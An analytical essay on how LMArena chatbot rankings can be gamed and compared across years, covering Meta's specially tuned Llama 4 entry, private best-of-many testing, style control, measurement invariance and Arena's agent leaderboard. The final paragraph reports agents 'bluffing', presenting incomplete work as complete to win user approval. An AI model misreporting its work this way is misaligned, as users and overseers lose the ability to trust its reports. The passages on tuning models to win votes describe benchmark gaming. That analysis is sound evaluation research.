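In the best-known case, from April 2025, Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which placed near the top of the text ranking. Meta had customized it to appeal to voters and released a different version to the public. Arena wrote in a statement on 8 April, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the site and promised to tighten its policies.

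The public version ranked 86th overall on LMArena in October 2025. Meta's tuning accounts for only part of the gap between the two versions, because six months of new models had also pushed older ones down the list. But anyone who treats "Llama 4 Maverick" as a single, unchanged model will wrongly conclude that voters' opinion of it collapsed.

Adjusting for emoji and tone lowered the experimental version on the leaderboard, so style control can correct for some of this tuning, but only for the features it includes. If a developer finds that voters like an opening compliment or a confident last sentence, adding one raises the model's score until someone measures that feature and adjusts for it.

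### Testing many versions in private

A company can also test several versions of a model on the site under code names and publish only the one voters like best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out. They argue that choosing the best result inflates scores, and that a few large companies got most of the benefit.

Choosing the best of many test results can raise a model's score through luck alone. With 3,000 votes in close battles, the standard error of a score is about 6 points. If a company entered 50 identical copies of a model, the highest score would typically be about 14 points above the true value, or a little over two standard errors. LMArena's estimate for 50 tests and 3,000 votes is about 11 points. It dismissed a figure of more than 100 points, saying it came from a simulation whose spread the critics had chosen arbitrarily.

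Both sides also discussed a test in which the same model, entered twice, scored 1069 and 1054. LMArena replied that the margins of error (about 27 and 20 points) overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That's correct, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes the higher of two scores. The reply is more convincing about the size of the problem, because 11 points matter near the top of the ranking and hardly anywhere else.

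LMArena added that the bias disappears as votes come in after the release. If 3,000 votes from the testing period overstate a model's score by 11 points and continue to count, 2,000 new votes reduce the excess to about 6.6 points, and 27,000 reduce it to about 1. LMArena planned to treat heavily tested models as provisional until they had 2,000 new votes, so a model could lose that label while more than half of the excess remained in its score. Models that left the site soon after their release are the most likely to have kept it. Researchers can exclude votes from before the release if the dates are available.

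If the 27 versions really differed, voters did prefer the best one, and it will keep that advantage in fresh votes. LMArena considers this a benefit of private testing, since it helps companies find their best model. Arena has also defended the wider practice, writing that it's "a positive thing" when testing and data help models suit millions of people.

That's a reasonable view for someone choosing a chatbot today, but it makes comparisons over time harder. A model selected by the voters of 2025 has an advantage with those voters that a model from 2023, built before anyone paid much attention to Arena, didn't have. If tastes then change, the selected model's score may fall more than its rivals' scores.

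When a model's score falls after release, the timing can help show whether the early score was lucky or the model was fitted to a passing taste among voters. A lucky score should drop towards its true value as soon as fresh votes arrive, and then stay there. If the model was fitted to a passing taste, its score would be steady at first and decline over months. Calculating the score separately for each month since the release would show which pattern occurred, provided the model has enough votes.

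### Training on Arena's data

Companies whose models appear more often also receive more votes and prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The claim that such data can improve performance by up to 112% comes from their training experiment, in which Arena data more than doubled a small model's win rate on Arena prompts.

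LMArena objects that an AI model, rather than human voters, judged this test. The objection has some merit. By Arena's formula, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent would equal a gain of about 205 points, but the experiment doesn't show that human voters would have produced as large a gain. An AI judge may reward a familiar style even more than people do.

The experiment still makes it likely that Arena data help to some extent, but it doesn't show what the model learned. The model may have become better at the kinds of tasks people bring to the site, or it may have picked up the length and layout that win votes. Recalculating the win rates with style control would give a first indication. If most of the gain disappeared, that would suggest the model had mainly learned presentation.

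### When length is part of the quality

Style control removes the effect of length, but an answer is often longer because it contains more. Suppose model A writes a longer cover letter than model B because A's letter explains a five-year employment gap that B's ignores. Voters have a good reason to prefer A's letter. If A's answers are one standard deviation longer and it wins 60% of its battles, its ordinary lead is 70 points. Style control removes 43 of those points, leaving 27.

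LMSYS acknowledged from the start that length can go with quality. For example, explaining the reasoning step by step can make an answer both longer and more accurate. The regression measures how much more often longer answers win, but it doesn't separate useful explanation from padding, so the length coefficient is an average of the two effects. The resulting correction is too small for models that pad their answers and too large for models that explain their reasoning.

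Scale AI's arena is an even clearer case. It adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting, after finding that people preferred answers that took longer to appear. Perhaps voters take a delay as a sign of careful thought. But some models are slow because they work through the problem before answering, and in Scale AI's data these did better on the most difficult prompts. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. Some of that fall may be a fair correction for voters' bias toward slow answers, but the rest penalizes the model for the reasoning that improved its answers.

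Liu tested whether style merely stands in for quality. Using about 98,000 battles from 2025, Liu predicted the winner from eleven text features, such as word count, bold passages and flattery, without looking at the content. Liu scored the predictions by how often they ranked a random win above a random loss, so guessing would score 50%. Style alone scored 65.6%. In battles between models whose overall win rates were within five points of each other, style still scored 58.5%, while predictions based on which models were competing scored only 53%. Liu concludes that when models are equally good, "formatting decides the winner".

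That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. A prediction that is right 58.5% of the time leaves most of the outcome unexplained. The low figure for the models' identity is almost inevitable when the models picked have similar win rates. Most importantly, two models can be equally good overall while one answers a particular question better. If the better answer is also the fuller one, style will predict the winner even when voters care only about substance.

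In the same analysis, the weight on word count fell by 76% in the close battles, from 0.58 to 0.14. Much of the apparent preference for length in the raw votes therefore seems to come from strong models writing more, which is a good reason to include the models' strengths in the calculation, as Arena does. Liu also found that flattery had no detectable effect. This is consistent with the results on cheerful answers, since an answer can be enthusiastic without flattering the user.

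An experiment could separate length from substance much better than another regression. A researcher could take a few hundred stored answers and have an editor cut each to half its length while keeping the same facts and steps. People would then choose between the two versions without knowing which was the original. The share who preferred the long version would measure the value of length by itself. To test formatting the same way, the editor would only need to remove the headings and bold type. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of this kind. Repeating the experiment every year with the same pairs would also show directly whether the taste for length had changed.

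For now, the ordinary and adjusted scores can serve as estimates under opposite assumptions about the value of longer answers. For example, a model might gain 30 points on a rival between two years in the ordinary scores but only 12 in the adjusted ones. The improvement was 30 points if all the extra length was useful, and 12 if it was all padding. If only some of it was useful, the improvement was probably between 12 and 30 points, as long as voters' taste for length stayed the same.

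## Deciding whether two rankings measure the same thing

Adjusting two rankings for style only helps if voters in both years wanted roughly the same things from an answer. Psychologists have a similar worry when they give a questionnaire to two groups, or to one group twice. They need measurement invariance, which means that the measure relates to the underlying quality (the construct) in the same way each time. According to *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, a study of a children's intelligence test, scores should differ only if people differ in what the test measures. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) discusses the same requirement for surveys of values and attitudes, including surveys repeated over time.

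On an arena, the equivalent requirement is that the gap between two models changes only if the models do.

### Three levels of invariance

The usual test needs a questionnaire with several questions about one trait. Each answer follows the formula

answer = τ + λ × trait + error

where λ is how strongly the answer responds to the trait, and τ is the typical answer of someone at the trait's zero point. *Who plays a more crucial role in adolescent well‐being*, which surveyed teenagers three times, uses the standard three levels. Configural invariance means that the same questions reflect the same trait each time. Metric invariance means that each λ also stays the same, and scalar invariance means that each τ does too. A level fails if requiring it makes the formula fit the answers noticeably worse.

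Different comparisons need different levels of invariance. In *Psychological and Behavioral Pathways from Perceived Teacher Support to School Belonging*, a study of vocational students, metric invariance held for all four questionnaires, but scalar invariance did not hold consistently. The study could still examine how students' sense of belonging related to their teachers' support. It couldn't have shown whether average belonging rose, because a higher average might only mean that students used the answer scale differently.

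Nobody can run this test directly on arena votes, because a battle asks only one question. (The study of teenagers couldn't test two of its own scales because they had only two questions each.) But the levels carry over if we imagine that a voter judges an answer like this:

perceived quality = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × warmth + w₃ × brevity + …

The voter picks the answer with the higher total, or rejects both if neither reaches a threshold.

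| Level | Claim that needs it | Sign that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The same qualities matter | X's lead over Y has changed because the models have | A feature that had no effect on votes in one period has a clear effect in the other |
| Voters trade them off in the same proportions | The same claim | Gaps between frozen models don't all grow or shrink by the same proportion |
| The threshold is the same | More answers are acceptable than before | Frozen pairs get more or fewer "both are bad" votes |

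For the first level, if naming sources made no difference to votes in 2023 but gave an answer a 20-point advantage in 2026, the newer ranking would partly measure something that the older one did not. Another sign of a difference would be a loop that appears in only one period, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A on the same kind of prompt. One number per model can't describe a loop, so some further quality must be affecting the votes.

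The second level is the most likely to cause trouble for a ranking. Suppose A is two units more accurate than B, and B is three units warmer. If a unit of accuracy is worth 40 Arena points and a unit of warmth 20, A leads by 80 − 60 = 20 points. If warmth later rises to 30 points, B leads by 10, although neither model has changed. If both weights halve instead, their ratio stays the same and every gap halves, so A leads by 10. A scale factor can correct for this when linking the two periods.

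The third level clearly failed in 2023–24, since the share of rejections for frozen pairs kept rising. It fails whenever that share changes for reasons other than harder prompts or a changed site, regardless of the gaps. The second level seems to have held roughly in 2024, at least on average, because the stronger model kept winning the same share of decisive votes in Chen and colleagues' data. Arena in 2024 was therefore much like the study of vocational students, in that relationships were comparable over time but absolute levels weren't.

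### The procedure in order

1. **Find the frozen models with votes in both periods.** Match exact versions, since a product name can cover several models. If there are none, the votes can't link the two sets of scores directly.
2. **Recompute both rankings under one set of rules**, using only the votes from each period. LMArena's open-source ranking package can do this, and it comes with a worked example of style control.
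3. **Hold language and category fixed.** Either compare like with like, such as English coding prompts, or combine the groups with the same weights in both periods. One classifier has to label all the prompts.
4. **Compare gaps, and ignore levels**, since the two rankings may have different zeros.
5. **Report what you couldn't hold fixed**, and say which way it could have pushed the result.

It makes sense to check for changes in rules and prompts first, because either can look exactly like a change in what voters value. If GPT-4's lead over a rival shrinks by 30 points, but by only 5 once both periods have the same share of coding prompts, then at most 5 points of the drop can be due to a change in voters' tastes.

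If the gaps that remain after step 3 are the same in both rankings, within their margins of error, there's no sign that the rankings measure different things, although wide margins could hide a real difference. If all the gaps have shrunk by about a third, the voters are probably less consistent but value the same things. If one model has gained on the others and another has fallen back, the two rankings measure at least partly different preferences.

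### Applying it to the public votes

The two largest public sets of votes are eight months apart. The log of 1.8 million battles ends on 14 August 2024, and LMArena collected the other set, of 140,000 conversations, between 17 April and 25 July 2025.

It is difficult to find models that appear in both sets of votes. LMArena's analysis of the 2025 votes names nine competing models. Eight of them came out in 2025, so they can't appear in a log that ends in 2024: o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B and two versions of Gemini 2.5. The ninth, chatgpt-4o-latest, was on the site in both periods, but OpenAI kept changing the model behind that name. The leaderboard's entry for it refers to a version from March 2025, seven months after the log ends.

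Mixtral is in both the older log and LMArena's 2025 score charts. But it serves as the anchor in the charts, and its score there could come entirely from old votes. So none of the models that LMArena discusses is a safe link.

Any usable link must be among the other models in the release, which has decisive votes on 52. The likeliest candidates joined the site in mid-2024 and stayed, such as the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini. By the spring of 2025 the site had almost stopped showing most of its older models, so the list is probably short and may be empty. Comparing the model names in the two files would settle this in a few minutes. What a researcher can do next depends on the result:

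| Shared frozen models | Possible comparison |
|---|---|
| None | Rankings within each period, and the effect of style on votes |
| One | Scores on one scale, with no way to check the link |
| Two | One gap, but no way to tell a general shrinkage from a change in one model's favor |
| Three or more | Several gaps, which can show whether the proportions changed |

Limited precision also makes the rankings harder to compare. Moondra and colleagues counted 89,193 decisive votes in the 2025 release, or about 3,400 battles per model but only 67 per pair of models. The gap between two shared models would have a margin of error of about 83 points if it were estimated only from their direct battles. Including their battles against all other models reduces this to roughly 17 points.

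Each further step reduces precision. Keeping only the first vote in each conversation, to match the older interface, widens the margin to about 20 points. Keeping only English coding prompts leaves perhaps one vote in seven and widens the margin to about 55 points, at which point only a very large change in taste would be visible. Combining a few large groups with fixed weights makes more sense than studying one small group.

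Only the 2025 release includes the prompt text, so getting consistent labels would require running the older classifier on those prompts with the same instructions as before.

Even a careful comparison would not control for several changes. The voters of 2025 were mostly different people, coding requests had probably become harder, and the option to continue after a vote may have changed when people chose to vote. If a gap changed by 40 points, it would be fair to say that the preferences recorded on the site had changed, but not that people had changed their minds.

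We can compare voters' style preferences across two periods even if no model appears in both. If length mattered ten times as much to voters as a list in one period and three times as much in the other, measured in the same units, they had changed how they traded off these features. This comparison covers only features counted in the files, so it would miss a change in how much voters value accuracy.

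### Three claims about rankings

**"Gemini 4 Argon beat Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month."** On the leaderboard of 22 November 2026, Argon had 1520 points and Opus had 1507. Arena's changelog shows that both joined the text leaderboard in the last week of September, so largely the same crowd judged them under the same rules. Given the margins of error published that week, Argon's lead is 13 points, plus or minus about 8. The claim holds for this period, although a lead of that size means Argon would win only about 52 of 100 matchups against Opus. Testing the claim for November alone would require scores calculated from only that month's votes. This is the easiest kind of claim to support because it doesn't depend on whether voters' standards changed between 2023 and 2026.

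**"The best model of November 2026 is so many points above the GPT-4 of 2023."** Arena gave the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 points. The size of its lead depends heavily on which GPT-4 figure someone subtracts:

| GPT-4 version and score | How the scale was fixed | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| March version, 1201 | December 2023 ranking by LMSYS, no anchor stated | 326 |
| June version, 1152 | The same ranking | 375 |
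| June version, 1000 | Chen and colleagues set this model at 1000 | 527 |

All three subtractions are invalid because the scores come from different calculations with different zero points. Mixtral can't have anchored the first two because it joined the site after that ranking.

The November leaderboard allows a better estimate. Its overview ranks GPT-4's March version 307th but gives no score for it. Granite 4.1 8B has 1305 points and ranks higher, apparently at 294th. GPT-4 therefore has at most 1305 points, so the leader is at least 222 points ahead, which corresponds to a win rate of at least 78% against GPT-4.

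The true lead is probably not much larger, since only about a dozen models rank between Granite and GPT-4. If neighboring models there are one to three points apart, GPT-4 has between 1265 and 1290 points and the lead is about 235 to 260. GPT-4's score would then have risen by 65 to 90 points since December 2023, although the model itself did not change. Subtracting its old score from the leader's current score would overstate the lead by the same amount.

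It is accurate to say that Arena's style-controlled ranking of 22 November 2026 puts Gemini 4 Carbon at least 222 points above GPT-4's March 2023 version. Although both scores come from one leaderboard, the gap doesn't show that voters in 2026 compared the two models directly, because Arena connects votes from different years through a chain of other models.

Arena makes a similar comparison when it reports that the average score of the top five models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. That rise of almost 500 points comes from comparing scores directly across dates, so it includes any changes to the scale's zero point and the rules. A safer method is to use the archive of old leaderboards to plot the gap between the leader's score and a frozen model's score on each date. Ranks are not a substitute for scores because they can change as models are added. GPT-4's March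 version fell five places in the four days after Arena's list of 18 November, as the list grew by five models.

The claim **"People are now more satisfied with AI answers"** requires either the same threshold for satisfaction throughout or a clear statement that "satisfied" means satisfied by today's standards. By those standards, the right measure is the raw share of "both are bad" votes, which was about 20% in both May 2023 and August 2024. The starting month affects the comparison, though, because Chen and colleagues found monthly shares as low as 13.8% in between.

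Judged by a fixed standard, the answers improved a great deal. Rejections rose by 17.8 points within frozen pairs but by only 1.2 points overall, so newer, better models must have offset roughly 16.6 points. By 2026, voters were rejecting the leading models' answers much less often, which is better evidence for the claim. But this evidence covers only people who chose to vote on Arena, and people unhappy with AI may have stopped visiting.

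### A fixed yardstick or a current one

The satisfaction claim has two reasonable answers because people want different things from a ranking. One side wants a fixed yardstick. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a Progress Index intended to keep one scale over time, so that models released years apart can be compared. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the simplest version,

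P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

where each model has an ability and each question a difficulty. This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with a question in place of the opposing chatbot. A question keeps its difficulty when people's expectations rise, which an arena voter's threshold doesn't. The method still has weaknesses. A question becomes easier if its answer gets into the training data, and a set of questions from 2023 can't cover work that nobody gave to chatbots then.

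In December 2023, Arena's founders at LMSYS argued instead that conventional tests could miss the nuances of preference and open-ended conversation, and that feedback from real users gave "the most direct signals". Arena (2026) calls its ranking of agents "a living measurement" and updates it as new work comes in. On this view, a model that no longer meets people's needs should fall in the ranking, even if its answers haven't changed.

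Each side is right for a different use. Suppose someone was happy with any well-written cover letter in 2023, but by 2026 expects the chatbot to read the job advertisement and research the employer first. A person choosing a chatbot today needs a ranking based on the new expectation. A researcher measuring progress needs to apply the same expectation to both years, because the higher demands would otherwise hide some of the improvement.

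Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both a current measure and one with a fixed standard, using frozen models or stored answers to correct for changes in voters' standards.

Arena's text ranking is neither of these, because it pools votes from every period and its changelog doesn't describe any weighting of newer votes over older ones. A second ranking based only on the last three months of votes would provide a current measure, though it would have to leave out most retired models.

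### Quality, persuasion or taste

Even two perfectly comparable rankings might not measure how good the answers are. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) write in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive answers are "to typical users on typical queries". They mainly argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible, but their point about leaderboards doesn't depend on that claim.

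The cited evidence that Arena's voters prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a plain correct one is thin. It consists of findings by Singh and colleagues about private testing and unequal access to data, which support only the view that companies can fit models to those voters. Meta's specially tuned version of Llama 4 is closer to evidence of voters' taste, since it did well with a cheerful style that many of them enjoyed.

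The public conversations would allow a more direct test. A researcher could select battles in which one answer is correct and the other is wrong, and count how often the correct one wins. To look for persuasion, the researcher could check whether confident wrong answers win more often than hesitant wrong ones. To look for taste, the researcher could check whether some groups of voters consistently prefer one kind of answer when both are correct.

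Because the text is available from both the spring of 2023 and the summer of 2025, this test could also compare the two periods without any shared models. If the correct answer won 80% of the time in 2023 and 70% in 2025, accuracy would seem to matter less to voters in 2025. That conclusion would hold only if the mistakes were equally easy to spot in both periods. A 2023 model might get a capital city wrong, while a 2025 model might misstate one condition in a legal argument. Voters could miss the second mistake however much they cared about accuracy.

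Landgrebe and Smith also cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. This can distort a comparison between years even if the voters stay the same. If developers learn to win votes without improving the substance of their models' answers, a 100-point lead in 2026 represents less real improvement than one in 2023. Checking frozen models from 2023 wouldn't reveal the problem, because their developers had little opportunity to optimize for Arena's votes.

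In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that takes account of factual accuracy as well as preference. A model that falls a long way when the accuracy adjustment is applied was probably winning votes with answers that contained more errors than its rivals'. The adjusted and ordinary scores measure different things, so a comparison over time should use only one of them.

The same applies to scores that don't come from votes. On 30 July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates ratings for models that don't yet have enough human votes. Arena says it calibrates these ratings, but a switch from an estimated rating to a voted one can still look like a change in the model. Replacing human judges with AI can also introduce a new bias. Arena reported in September that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did.

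### Ranking agents by what happens during the work

On 4 June 2026 Arena opened a leaderboard for agents that mostly does without votes between two answers. A user gives a task to one randomly chosen model, which can search the web, write files and run commands. Arena then measures what happens. At the launch it used five signals:

- whether the user confirmed that the task had succeeded
- whether the user praised the work more than they complained about it
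- whether the model successfully dealt with corrections ("Steerability")
- how many attempts it took to recover from a failed command ("Bash Recovery")
- whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse a session goes with a given model than with the average one:

net improvement = average outcome with the model − average outcome across all models

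Arena averages the results with equal weights. It also gives recent sessions more weight, so this ranking follows current use much more closely than the text ranking does.

The zero point therefore moves whenever a model joins. Suppose three models complete 60%, 50% and 40% of their tasks. Their average is 50%, so their net improvements are +10, 0 and −10. If a fourth model joins with 70%, the average rises to 55%, and the original three now have +5, −5 and −15. Each score has fallen by 5 points although the completion rates are the same, but the gaps between the three are still 10 points. Here, too, a comparison over time should use the gaps.

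Arena changed the meaning of two signals in the autumn of 2026. On 30 September, it announced that Steerability had only measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after a correction, so a model that rarely made mistakes got no credit for avoiding them. The new version judges every turn that can be assessed, and counts repeated corrections more heavily than a single correction that the model resolves at once.

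Changing the definition of a score can reverse a ranking. Suppose that, in 100 turns each, model X needs 20 corrections and responds well to 16, while model Y needs four and responds well to three. On the old definition, X leads by 80% to 75%. If the new score were the share of turns that needed no correction, Y would lead by 96% to 80%.

Twelve days later, Arena replaced Bash Recovery with Bash Reliability. Bash is a program for running typed commands. The old signal covered only sessions with a failed command and counted the attempts until a command succeeded, even if that command was unrelated to the original problem. The new signal is the number of failures per command, so sessions without failures count in a model's favor. Arena also replaced its simple rules for spotting failures with an AI judge, because the rules sometimes classified searches with no results as errors and missed errors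 inside longer commands.

The order can also reverse here. Suppose two models each run 200 commands. The first makes two mistakes and recovers from each on the third retry, so six of its commands fail, or 3%. The second makes 20 mistakes but fixes each on the first retry, so 10% of its commands fail. The second model ranks higher under the old definition, and the first ranks higher under the new one.

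Arena reported that many models shifted after the second change. It promised to publish recalculated scores for earlier dates under both new definitions, and those are the scores to use for any comparison that crosses the autumn of 2026. The headline ranking has another break on 18 November, when Arena introduced the Agent Arena Index, which has four signals and no longer includes the one for nonexistent tools. Arena's help page from that day still describes parts of the old definitions, so the changelog is the better source.

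These signals still depend on human judgment. A user who has become harder to please will complain more and make more corrections, even if the agent works as well as before. If users become stricter with all models equally, comparing each model with the average removes much of the effect. The failure rate for commands depends less on users' standards, but it can rise when users bring harder tasks.

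Arena also found that agents occasionally presented incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the claim may well press the approve button, and the task then counts as a success. In October, Arena added a separate Alignment Index, based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models, that counts such false claims as failures. A model that ranks well for completed tasks but badly for false claims of completion may be getting some of its approvals from users who didn't check the work.
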